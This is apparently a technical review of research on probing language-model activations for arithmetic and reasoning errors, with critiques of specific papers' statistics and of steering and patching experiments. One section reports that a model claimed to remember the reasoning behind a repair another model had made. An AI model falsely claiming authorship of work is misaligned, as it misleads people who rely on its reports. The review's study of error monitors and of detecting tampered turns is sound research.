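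But a probe may be able to detect the wrong number from the text alone, even if the model hasn't registered the error. Goel and colleagues also trained probes on the average activation over all tokens. At layer 0, each token is represented only by its embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token appears. A probe on the average of these embeddings scored about 0.91 in the model for which they report it. They attribute this to tokens after the error that reflect its processing, but that can't be right, because the model hasn't processed anything at layer 0. The probe can only have used which words and digits the text contains.

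The readings at the last token fit this explanation. The last token is the same in both contexts, so the score at layer 0 is exactly 0.5. In the first layer it rises by between 0.38 and 0.41, to about 0.9, which is roughly what the words by themselves allow. One layer can easily copy information about earlier tokens to the end of the text, but it probably can't check a calculation. In the work of Poulis and colleagues, true and false arithmetic statements separated only in much later layers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which studied errors that models made themselves, found probes near chance until about layer 15.

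A probe might detect the planted errors from regularities in the data. A result multiplied by ten is unusually large for its template, and a changed unit doesn't match the question. If the templates mostly produce round numbers, 181 is also unusual, and a probe could detect it without having been trained on off-by-one errors. Splitting the data by problem doesn't remove these regularities, because all 500 problems came from twelve templates, and the training set nearly always contains problems from the same template as a held-out one.

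The later layers still raise the score from about 0.9 to 0.99, and some of that gain may come from real checking. To find out how much, an experimenter needs to train a classifier on the text alone and see what the activations add. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* makes this comparison for models' own errors. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes it for a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes on six open models separated the two kinds of text well, but so did simple classifiers that used only short sequences of words. The probes' success is therefore no evidence that the models had formed a view about who wrote the text.

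Laubrock also found that probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model he tested, including statements with a negation. Yet several base models, which had not been trained as assistants, made poor use of this information in their answers about negated statements, and later training largely fixed this. So a model can carry information about truth that it doesn't use in its answers, but in the arithmetic experiment it isn't clear that the information is about truth.

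The models' low accuracy on clean problems weakens the claim that they knew the planted result was wrong, but doesn't rule it out, because a model that fails the last step of a problem may still be able to check the first. The rejection condition requires asking the model in a fresh conversation whether the planted result is right, and Goel and colleagues didn't do this. So we don't know, for any given trace, whether the model would have rejected the number it went on to use.

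### Foreign, surprising or false

The models didn't write the planted errors, so a probe might in principle respond to a change of author. Authorship leaves a strong trace in activations. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had models summarise news articles and trained a linear classifier to tell these summaries from human ones. The classifier scored above 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Goel and colleagues also used, even when the article wasn't shown.

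In the arithmetic experiment, though, the program wrote both the correct and the wrong turns, so authorship alone can't separate them. Authorship would matter in an experiment that compared planted errors with correct answers the model wrote itself. It also matters when a probe trained on text from a program is used to monitor a model's own replies.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, separated text a model didn't write from text it disagrees with by using questions of taste, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted an argument for either the model's usual choice or the other option into the assistant's turn, in some cases as a complete earlier reply. An argument for the other option differs from what the model would have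 written, but it isn't false, because the question has no correct answer.

The experiment measured whether the model, when asked, said that someone had tampered with its turns, and whether it returned to its usual choice. Claude Opus 4.5 reported tampering for 9% to 35% of the inserted texts that opposed its preference, depending on where they were inserted, and never disowned a turn that it had written. It often showed one reaction without the other. When the inserted text was an earlier reply, the model returned to its own choice without reporting tampering in 28% of cases, and reported tampering but kept the inserted choice in 4%.

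Claude Opus 4.5 reported inserted text and abandoned the inserted position in response to different cues. When another model had rephrased the text, the odds of reporting it rose almost fivefold, but the odds of abandoning the position hardly changed. When the text argued against Claude's usual choice, the odds of abandoning the position were 32 times higher, and the odds of reporting the text were less than twice as high. A model can therefore abandon a position it wouldn't normally take without recognizing that someone else wrote the text, or recognize this without abandoning the position. Answering 360 after a planted 190 doesn't show that the model noticed the planting.

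Models can also confuse correctness with authorship. When shown records of coding work, some models were more likely to claim the successful ones as their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it remembered the whole thought process behind a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. A model might therefore judge a planted error to be foreign, meaning text it didn't write, because the error is wrong, so a probe trained to detect foreign text could end up detecting wrong answers.

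Wang and colleagues also asked fourteen models to rate how likely it was that someone had replaced a given turn in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.505, which is about chance, although Ardoin and colleagues could read authorship from its activations almost perfectly in a different task. When simply told to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. Even the models that were better at detecting replaced turns rarely mentioned them unless asked, so the absence of hedging in the arithmetic experiment is weak evidence of what those models could have reported.

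A probe could also be detecting surprise. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents how unlikely the latest token was according to its own predictions. Steering the activations towards higher surprise made the model less certain of the next token, so the representation affects the model's behavior. If a model predicts 180 after "12 × 15 =", the token 190 will produce high surprise. A probe that picked up this surprise would separate the two conversations, and its signal would depend on the model's arithmetic, but it would respond the same way to a correct number to which the model had assigned a low probability.

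Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied how a model determines whether its reply was prefilled. The model compares the text with what it had intended to write, and it seems to do this only when asked. Changing the stored record of that intention after the reply was complete was enough to reverse its answer, and the surprise representation played no part in the reversal. A model's later statement that it didn't write 190 is therefore poor evidence about any signal present when 190 first appeared.

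Including unexpected correct products and expected wrong ones guards against a probe that detects only surprise. To control for style as well, an experimenter could plant both right and wrong products in the model's own style and in another model's. A probe for falsehood should score the wrong products higher in either style.

### From errors to snowballing

A probe that detects false claims could still make a poor alarm for snowballing. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 turns, and 200 of them (2%) have an error earlier in the conversation. If it flags 95% of these and 1% of the other 9,800, it raises 190 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about a third of its flags are false.

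Now suppose that half of the errors make the final answer wrong, and that the monitor's score is unrelated to which ones do. Then only 95 of the 288 flags, or 33%, precede a final answer that the error made wrong. A stricter cut-off would remove false alarms, but even with none left, only half of the flags would precede such an answer.

How many errors propagate depends heavily on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed numbers in the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model from 2024. The error reached the final answer in 6% to 9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and in 65% to 68% on multistep arithmetic. The size of the error made almost no difference, and adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it. For the same monitor, this gives very different results:

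| Share of errors that propagate | Flags before a wrong answer caused by the error | Share of all 288 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as on GSM8K | 11 | 4% |
| 50% | 95 | 33% |
| 66%, as on multistep arithmetic | 125 | 44% |

The errors that are easiest to detect aren't necessarily the ones that models correct. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found that mathematical errors planted in a model's reasoning often led it to check or backtrack, while changes of unit tended to pass without comment. For example, GPT-4o mini accepted an altered intermediate value, kept converting it and gave 9,600 seconds as its answer. Many of the questions didn't specify a unit, so not every such case is a clear failure. Goel and colleagues' probe detected several kinds of error perfectly, including wrong units, but a high probe score for a wrong unit would not be a reason to expect the model to recover.

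To predict snowballing, a detector has to estimate how much the error changes the outcome:

$$\Delta=P(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{error in context})-P(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{correct value in context})$$

If a model answers wrongly 90% of the time after 190 and 5% of the time after 180, Δ is 0.85. If it gets the final step wrong 90% of the time in either case, Δ is 0, and correcting the 190 won't help. Goel and colleagues approximated Δ with one answer for each context. One answer gives a noisy estimate when tokens are sampled at random, so many continuations of each version would give a better label. A probe could then learn to predict Δ directly. Producing these labels would take far more computing time than labelling which contexts contain an error, but only for the training data.

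The detector also has to follow the conversation after the error, because the model may still correct it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each step of a model's reasoning twice, once for whether the step introduces an error and once for whether the reasoning so far is compromised. A later correction can reverse the second label, but the earlier step is still labeled wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 0.88 on individual steps and 0.73 on whether the reasoning was compromised at its end. The drop was smaller in a Qwen model and almost absent in a DeepSeek one.

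A monitor that waits to read only the final text would miss some errors that were detectable when they were introduced. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 false claims in a chain of four stages, where each stage passes its text to the next. Detectors found 244 of them at every stage. Another 37 were detectable only at the first stage, and 31 more were no longer detectable after the second. The paper says every claim was detectable at the first stage, but its own counts include seven that the detectors found only later.

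Activations may also improve error detection less than a probe's score suggests. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the information available from a model's output into one strong detector. Adding activations to it raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Goel and colleagues compared their probe only with individual output measures, which are much easier to beat than a combined detector.

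A second score that predicted propagation could improve the monitor considerably, even if it were far from perfect. Suppose it keeps 80% of the flags on errors that will propagate and 20% of all the others. About 115 of the original 288 flags would remain, and 76 of those (66%) would precede a wrong final answer that the error caused. The monitor would miss 24 of the 100 harmful errors instead of 5. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless interruption.

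## Errors the model made itself

An experimenter can insert 190 as the answer to 12 × 15 even when the model can multiply the two numbers correctly. If the model writes 190 itself, something in its computation has gone wrong, and the same fault may well recur when it checks the answer, so it may not notice the error.

*Self-Correction Bench* gives an idea of how much harder a model's own errors are. It measured how much less often models recovered from a planted error in their own turn than from the same error in the user's:

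$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A model that recovers 80% of the time from the user's error and 28% of the time from the same error in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average over fourteen non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The models did much worse on errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, correcting only 4.3% to 10.8% of them even when they appeared in the user's turn. The models may have been unable to recognise many of the rest, regardless of whose turn they appeared in.

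A model's own errors are also harder to label than planted ones. A program that plants an error records its position, but a researcher studying the model's own errors may know only that the final answer is wrong. The first false statement could then come before or after the token that the probe reads. A program can also plant errors in easy and hard problems alike, whereas a model makes its own errors mostly on hard ones, so a probe that detects only difficulty will score well.

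### Labelling one equation at a time

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) solved the labelling problem by working with single equations. They gave three-digit sums to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, and read its activations at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. Both were right about 90% of the time in the last layers. If the two disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most versions of this detector were over 90% accurate on a set where the model got half the sums wrong.

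The probe that reads the true result does not seem to be adding the two numbers itself. Other probes could already read nearly all the digits of both numbers at layer 5, but the true result became readable only much later. Sun and colleagues infer that the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the right result, which the probe refines. The same evidence suggests that the error detectors aren't just picking out hard sums, since a sum's difficulty depends on its two numbers, yet the detectors were near chance in the early layers.

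They then used word problems from GSM8K that need only addition, changed the numbers, and told the model to write every step as an equation. If a response contained a wrong equation, they took the first wrong one as an example of an error. Otherwise, they took the first equation as a correct example. This gave 685 steps, about half of them wrong. The detectors stayed near chance until about layer 15 of 26, then rose sharply to between 80% and 90%.

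With examples chosen this way, a correct one is always the first equation in its response, while a wrong one can come later, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting how far the solution has got. But the researchers also applied probes trained only on plain sums, which have no earlier or later steps, to the word problems without further training. These probes were still about 85% accurate. When the model could phrase its reasoning freely, the best probe was 72% accurate.

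Sun and colleagues also used a detector to trigger rechecking. When it flagged a step, they inserted a remark that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo the equation. The detector flagged 178 errors and 22 correct steps. The model repaired at most 21 of the errors (11.8%) and, with most wordings of the remark, left all the correct steps unchanged. The model may not have computed the right sum, or it may have copied the wrong one, which was still in the text.

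In ordinary use, most of a detector's flags would be false, because Gemma gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. A detector that caught 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct sums would raise about five false flags for every correct one.

The timing matters more for snowballing. At the equals sign the model hasn't stated a result yet, so the detector predicts an error in a known step and can't show that the model registers one afterwards. What it does suggest is that some of the right answer is available while the model writes the wrong one, much as in the cases where Yeom and colleagues found probability on the correct answer. (It would miss 12 × 15 = 190 altogether, since it checks only the first digit and 180 also begins with 1.)

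### A wrong final answer as the label

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about models' own errors. It concludes that models detect their reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in them. The researchers had nine models work step by step through problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then used a linear probe on the last token of each finished attempt to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

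The probes were trained on 100 problems. The middle column of scores comes from cross-validation, in which a probe trains on four fifths of them and predicts the remaining fifth, in rotation. Only five models also have scores on 200 separate problems.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
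| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The headline figure of 0.95 is for the 3B model. On separate problems, the 7B model from the same family reached only 0.737. The cross-validated scores are also somewhat inflated, because Yuan and colleagues used them to choose the best layer. The 1.5B model's score fell by almost 0.2 on new problems.

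The accuracies are stranger than the AUROCs, because the 72B model solved only 33% of the problems while the smaller 3B model from the same family solved 53%. The appendix lists a 512-token limit for the reasoning, and larger models may write longer solutions. If many attempts hit the limit and were counted as wrong, the errors were easy to detect, since a text that breaks off mid-calculation is very different from one that ends with an answer. This is a guess, but it would also explain why all five AUROCs above 0.9 come from models that solved 53% or less of the problems.

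When asked to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, the models averaged 4.87 after correct attempts and 4.55 after wrong ones. In 65% of the wrong attempts, the rating was at least 4 and the probe score was above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues call these attempts unfaithful. The ratings were more informative than the averages suggest. For the 3B model, they separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.674, about the same as the probability the model assigned to its own text (0.676). The probe did far better than either, and better than checking whether five sampled answers agree (0.823).

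### Awareness of an error or a hard problem

One of the paper's examples shows why a wrong final answer is a poor label for this purpose. A farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question is how much milk he collects in a week. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. At the end of the attempt, the probe's error score was 0.932, and the model rated its confidence at 5. But the first step was correct, so a probe that flagged the attempt at that point could only have been predicting a later error.

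Yuan and colleagues' probe scored 0.787 on first steps alone, which they describe as 98% of its performance on full attempts. That percentage uses the full-attempt score of 0.800 from one table, based on 89 cases. Another table gives 0.953 for the same model on 200 problems, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Chance is 0.5, so the probe's improvement over chance on first steps is 96% of its improvement on full attempts by the first table and 63% by the second.

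A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.787 without any information about how the attempt is going. Suppose a model solves problem A in nine of ten attempts and problem B in one of ten, and a probe detects only which problem the model is attempting and scores A higher. Of the 100 possible pairs of a correct attempt and a wrong one, the probe ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.90.

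Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out the general rule:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A probe that detects only difficulty always scores 0.5 within a problem. With one attempt per problem, as in Yuan and colleagues' main results, λ is zero and the score does not measure performance within a problem. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of difficulty that did not use the attempt itself scored 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt another study's early-warning probe, which read only the first four tokens, and it scored 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them.

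To their credit, Yuan and colleagues ran a within-problem test too. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem. They report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, it converts to an AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

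where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Model | Problems with right and wrong attempts | Cohen's *d* | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The 3B model's 0.95 falls to about 0.65 when difficulty is held constant. The paper's text gives the range of *d* as 0.55 to 0.83, which leaves out the 14B model and includes a value that isn't in the paper's table. Each figure is rough because there are so few problems. Still, three of the five models show a moderate difference between attempts at the same problem, which difficulty can't explain. The test seems to cover only finished attempts, though, so it doesn't support the claim about first steps.

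The signal also develops differently across models. In the 7B model, the gap between the scores of right and wrong attempts grew from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38, as one would expect if the probe responds to mistakes as they accumulate. In the 3B model, the gap was widest at the first step, at 0.41, which looks more like a response to the difficulty of the problem.

As evidence that the error isn't apparent from the text, Yuan and colleagues report that a text classifier given the first step scores only 0.590. The classifier is a logistic regression on word counts, with more weight on unusual words, so it can't follow a calculation. It was also given only the text of the step, whereas the activations at that point depend on the problem too. A fair comparison would give the classifier the problem as well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends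 a control of this kind, which gives a classifier only features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords, and credits the probe only for its improvement over that classifier.

A better text classifier can close most of the gap with the probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a classifier based on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks. On finished attempts by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77, while the probe scored 0.81 on both. The activations improved the score, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

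### Finding the step that ruined the attempt

Subhnil and colleagues went on to ask which step was to blame. They cut a wrong attempt off at various points, had the model continue from each one several times, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. The best success rate from step *t* onwards is

$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}$$

where *V* is the chance of a right answer when the model continues from that step. The attempt counts as lost at the first step where this maximum falls to 0.1 or below. If it is that low before the model has written anything, the problem is simply too hard. If it never falls that low, another try from almost any point might have worked. The remaining attempts were recoverable until one step spoiled them, and these most resemble snowballing.

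The probe did worst on attempts spoiled by a single step, where it would have been most useful. In the 8B model, it gave 81% of these attempts at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the failed attempts that stayed recoverable. Its overall AUROC was 0.81 and its probabilities were well calibrated, so neither of these usual measures would have revealed the problem.

The probes also could not find the fatal step. This step usually comes late, with a median position about 70% of the way through an attempt in the 4B model and 75% in the 8B. A rule that always guesses a late step, using only the length of the attempt, did at least as well as each individual probe. A probe trained specifically to locate the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several such probes beat it in one of two settings, so the activations may contain a little more information about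 the step's location. The researchers suspect that their labels are too noisy to reveal it, since each is based on only 4 to 16 continuations. They also read many activations slightly too early.

A step can ruin the final answer without being false, as when a model chooses a correct but hopeless approach, and some false steps are slips that the model would usually repair later. To study whether a model registers a falsehood, it is therefore better to label steps by whether the statement itself is wrong. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) uses correctness labels for each step to look for the first error. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) does something similar with medical facts. Activations changed more erratically from one layer to the next in false steps than in true ones, especially in the middle and late layers, and the difference held among steps of similar complexity.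 Because this method averages over all the tokens of a step, it covers the false statement itself as well as the text leading up to it.

### Checking answers along the way

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so they leave a series of intermediate answers that researchers can check separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied six open models from early 2025 this way in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). (This is a different group from the one that named snowballing.) They split the reasoning wherever the model changed course with a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check", and had Gemini judge the answer in each piece. They then applied a probe at the last token of each piece.

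Most of the probes scored above 0.7 on new problems of the kind they had trained on, and many needed only a linear boundary. One probe scored 0.67 on logic puzzles, although the paper says that all of them exceeded 0.7. The best result was over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that test had just 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. Probes varied in how well they worked on other kinds of problems. For the 8B Llama model trained to reason at length, a probe trained on MATH problems scored 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.63 on logic puzzles. Probes on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than those on this model.

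These readings come after the model has given an answer but before it finishes writing, so their timing fits the definition of continuing a registered falsehood. But the scores pool different problems, so difficulty could account for part of them. One attempt often contains both right and wrong answers to the same problem, and comparing only those would be a simple way to test this.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from before the answer, and it too did better than chance. This result is again about likely failure, since the model had not yet given the answer. They mainly report accuracy, which rose from about 65% early in a piece to 79% at the end. Accuracy is misleading here because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so labeling every answer correct would have been right almost as often as the best probe.

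To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers stopped it as soon as the probe was confident enough in an answer. On MATH, this cut token use by 24% and hardly changed accuracy (88.2% against 88.6%). A stricter threshold cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. So the model often goes on checking after an answer that the probe already rates as right. This experiment is about right answers, so it doesn't show whether the model also ignores signs that an answer is wrong. The paper doesn't report what the model did next when the probe rated an answer as wrong, and a model that writes "wait" after such an answer may be responding correctly.

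### Output confidence and the wording of benchmarks

A probe's success at detecting a model's errors is weak evidence of anything hidden if the model's own probabilities reveal those errors just as well. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with output confidence, the length-adjusted probability of the model's answer, on 500 trivia questions. The seven models tested, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, are old, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest.

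| Model | Probe: AUROC | Output confidence: AUROC | Advantage of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 | −0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.025 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.081 |

Confidence outperformed the probe in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. The abstract puts the largest gap at 0.157, but the table supports only 0.101. The comparison isn't quite even, because confidence was computed over the whole answer, while the probe used activations from at most the first five positions. However, the researchers used the probe's best layer and position, which favored the probe. Later work by Li, Ma and Wang is consistent with this result, since adding activations to a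 strong output-based detector improved it very little.

Roy and colleagues see the probe's real advantage in timing, because it can read the activations before the model starts its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.630 at that point and 0.601 four tokens later. The decline was statistically significant in two of the seven models, but neither result remains significant after correcting for seven tests. (They report that one does, but its p-value is 0.012 and the corrected threshold is about 0.007.) A warning before the answer could be useful, for example to trigger a search, but at that point the model has not yet made a false statement that it could register.

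The wording of benchmark answers can also reveal which ones are correct. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which gave the model prewritten right and wrong answers. On one of these, HaluEval, a control that compared only the wording of the answers scored 0.98. The formula they print for this control would give a right answer and its wrong counterpart the same score, so the control they ran must have differed from it. Their own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, and 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

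Two supervised probes did well on a harder test, HaluBench, which doesn't put the correct answer in the prompt. They reached 0.91 in Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.77 for the control. On RAGTruth, where answers have to agree with source documents, the same two were at or slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method fell between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although their table has one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They also describe both datasets as live generation, but they seem to have used the same labelled answers for all twelve models they tested. If so, the probes were tested on mistakes that some other system had made, and the drop from 0.96 to 0.62 may be the paper's most relevant result on errors a model made itself.

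### Errors already made and failures still to come

Most of these probes do well at something, but only some of them read the activations after the model has made a mistake.

| Study and place of the reading | What the label marks | What a high score can concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, at the equals sign | The next digit is wrong | A likely failure, in a known step |
| Yuan and colleagues, after the first step | The final answer is wrong | A likely failure |
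| Yuan and colleagues, at the end of the attempt | The final answer is wrong | An earlier error, in an unknown step |
| Subhnil and colleagues, at the final step | The final answer is wrong | An earlier error, in an unknown step |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, after an intermediate answer | That answer is wrong | An earlier error, in a known answer |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, before an intermediate answer | The coming answer is wrong | A likely failure |
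| Roy and colleagues, before the answer | The coming answer is wrong | A likely failure |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, over a finished answer | The answer is wrong | An error already made, apparently by another system |

The intermediate answers come closest to meeting the conditions for snowballing, but none of these experiments tested whether the model went on to rely on an answer that the probe had classified as wrong.

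Sampling makes it possible to run this test on the model's own errors while keeping the control that planted errors give. An experimenter could have a model answer a multiplication that it sometimes gets wrong many times, and keep the runs that wrote the wrong product, 190, and the runs that wrote the correct one, 180, after identical text. The activations are the same in every run up to that number, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain a later difference between the runs. The rest of the test is the same as with planted errors, and it again needs some wrong products to which the model gave a high probability. If the probe scores the 190 runs as false and the model still answers 380, the probe has scored the model's own error as false while the model was continuing from it.

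## Changing internal states instead of outputs

If a probe marks a model's earlier answer of 190 as false just before the model answers 380, the model's internal state contains that information, but the model may not use it. A toy model with two internal numbers shows how this can happen. In every conversation collected so far, both numbers are 1 when an earlier claim is false and 0 when it is true. The toy model writes "Wait" and revisits the claim whenever the second number is 1. The first number has no effect on what it writes.

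A probe that reads the first number is always right, so its AUROC is 1. But resetting that number from 1 to 0 doesn't change what the model writes, while resetting the second number stops the model from going back to correct a false claim. More conversations of the same kind can't show which number affects the output, because the two always agree, so the experimenter has to change one without changing the other. If the model had only the first number, it would build on every false claim even though the probe detected each one.

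*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, likewise treats a representation that predicts truth as only a candidate for intervention.

### Steering and patching

In steering, the experimenter adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model generates. Let **h** be the activation vector and **ŵ** the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The experimenter subtracts α times the activation's component along **ŵ**:

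$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\alpha(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

The component that remains is (1 − α) times the original. Setting α to 1 removes it, 0.5 halves it and 2 reverses it.

In the toy model, a false claim gives **h** = (1, 1). The probe that reads only the first number has **ŵ** = (1, 0), so steering with α = 1 gives (0, 1), and the model still writes "Wait". Another, equally accurate probe might weight both numbers equally, with **ŵ** ≈ (0.71, 0.71). Steering along its direction gives (0, 0), and the model no longer writes "Wait". So when steering fails, the model may still be using the information along another direction, or at another layer or token. Marks and Tegmark found in practice that two kinds of probe with about the same accuracy gave directions with very different effects.

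In activation patching, the experimenter runs the conversation that says 180, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and inserts them at the same place in a run of the conversation that says 190. If the answer changes from 380 to 360, it depends on something in the replaced activations. That could be the number itself rather than whether the model represents it as true or false, so it also helps to run a separate test that copies only the component along the truth direction.

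Two results from 2023 raised hopes for such methods, though the models are long out of date. Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention, which uses probes to pick out attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and pushes their output along truth directions. This improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts containing false examples and found that removing certain attention heads in late layers reduced the harm from those examples. Those heads copied the false information forward, so removing them blocked the error without using any internal sign of falsehood. Later studies have tested directly whether a signal that detects errors can also be used to correct them.

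### Subtracting the sign of an error

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan and colleagues applied the steering formula to the direction their probe used to predict wrong final answers. The middle column follows from the formula.

| α | Component left along the error direction | Qwen2.5-3B: problems solved | Qwen2.5-7B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of it | 53% | 60% |
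| 0.5 | Half | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | None | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | Reversed | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | Reversed, 4 times as large | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | Reversed, 7 times as large | 47% | 64% |

The researchers conclude that the signal reflects how well the computation is going but can't redirect it. The gains from removing this one direction are small, and chance could easily produce them in a test of one or two hundred problems. The results rule out a large benefit from removing it in these two models.

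Subtracting the direction leaves open whether the models use the signal to catch mistakes. Subtraction would help if activity along the direction caused errors. But if the activity prompts the model to recheck its work, removing it can't correct anything and may prevent some corrections. To test for this, an experimenter has to add the direction and see whether the model goes back. The probe's success also came largely from detecting hard problems, and removing the information that a problem is hard doesn't help a model solve it.

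For patching, Yuan and colleagues chose problems that a model solved only some of the time. They took activations from a correct attempt and either inserted them into a new attempt or blended them with the new attempt's activations.

| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with those of a correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Blend in 30% of a correct attempt | 52% | 20% |
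| Blend in 50% of a correct attempt | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

They regard the collapse to 0% as their strongest evidence that the signal isn't causal. But blending the activations equally did more damage than replacing them outright, which suggests a problem with the method. Two attempts at the same problem use different words, so at a given position one may be in the middle of a multiplication while the other is stating a result. Averaging their activations may produce something unlike anything the model normally computes. The collapse therefore shows that this kind of blending doesn't work as a repair, but it is weak evidence about the error direction, because patching a whole vector changes everything the vector carries. Using conversations that are identical except that one has 180 where the other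 has 190 largely avoids the mismatch.

The 7B model's rise from 33% to 47% is hard to reconcile with the claim that every intervention failed. All the percentages for that model are consistent with a set of 15 problems. If so, the model went from five correct answers to seven, which is too small a gain to show that subtracting the direction works but is no evidence that it doesn't.

Roy and colleagues report a more complete failure. They steered seven older models along the direction that separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions, at six strengths ranging from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other. No wrong answer became right in any of these 42 settings. The models' reported accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers, so if the researchers steered all of them at every strength, they made roughly 14,500 attempts. If steering had often changed the answer,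 it should occasionally have produced the right one by chance. The lack of any corrections suggests that steering either left most answers as they were or turned them into nonsense.

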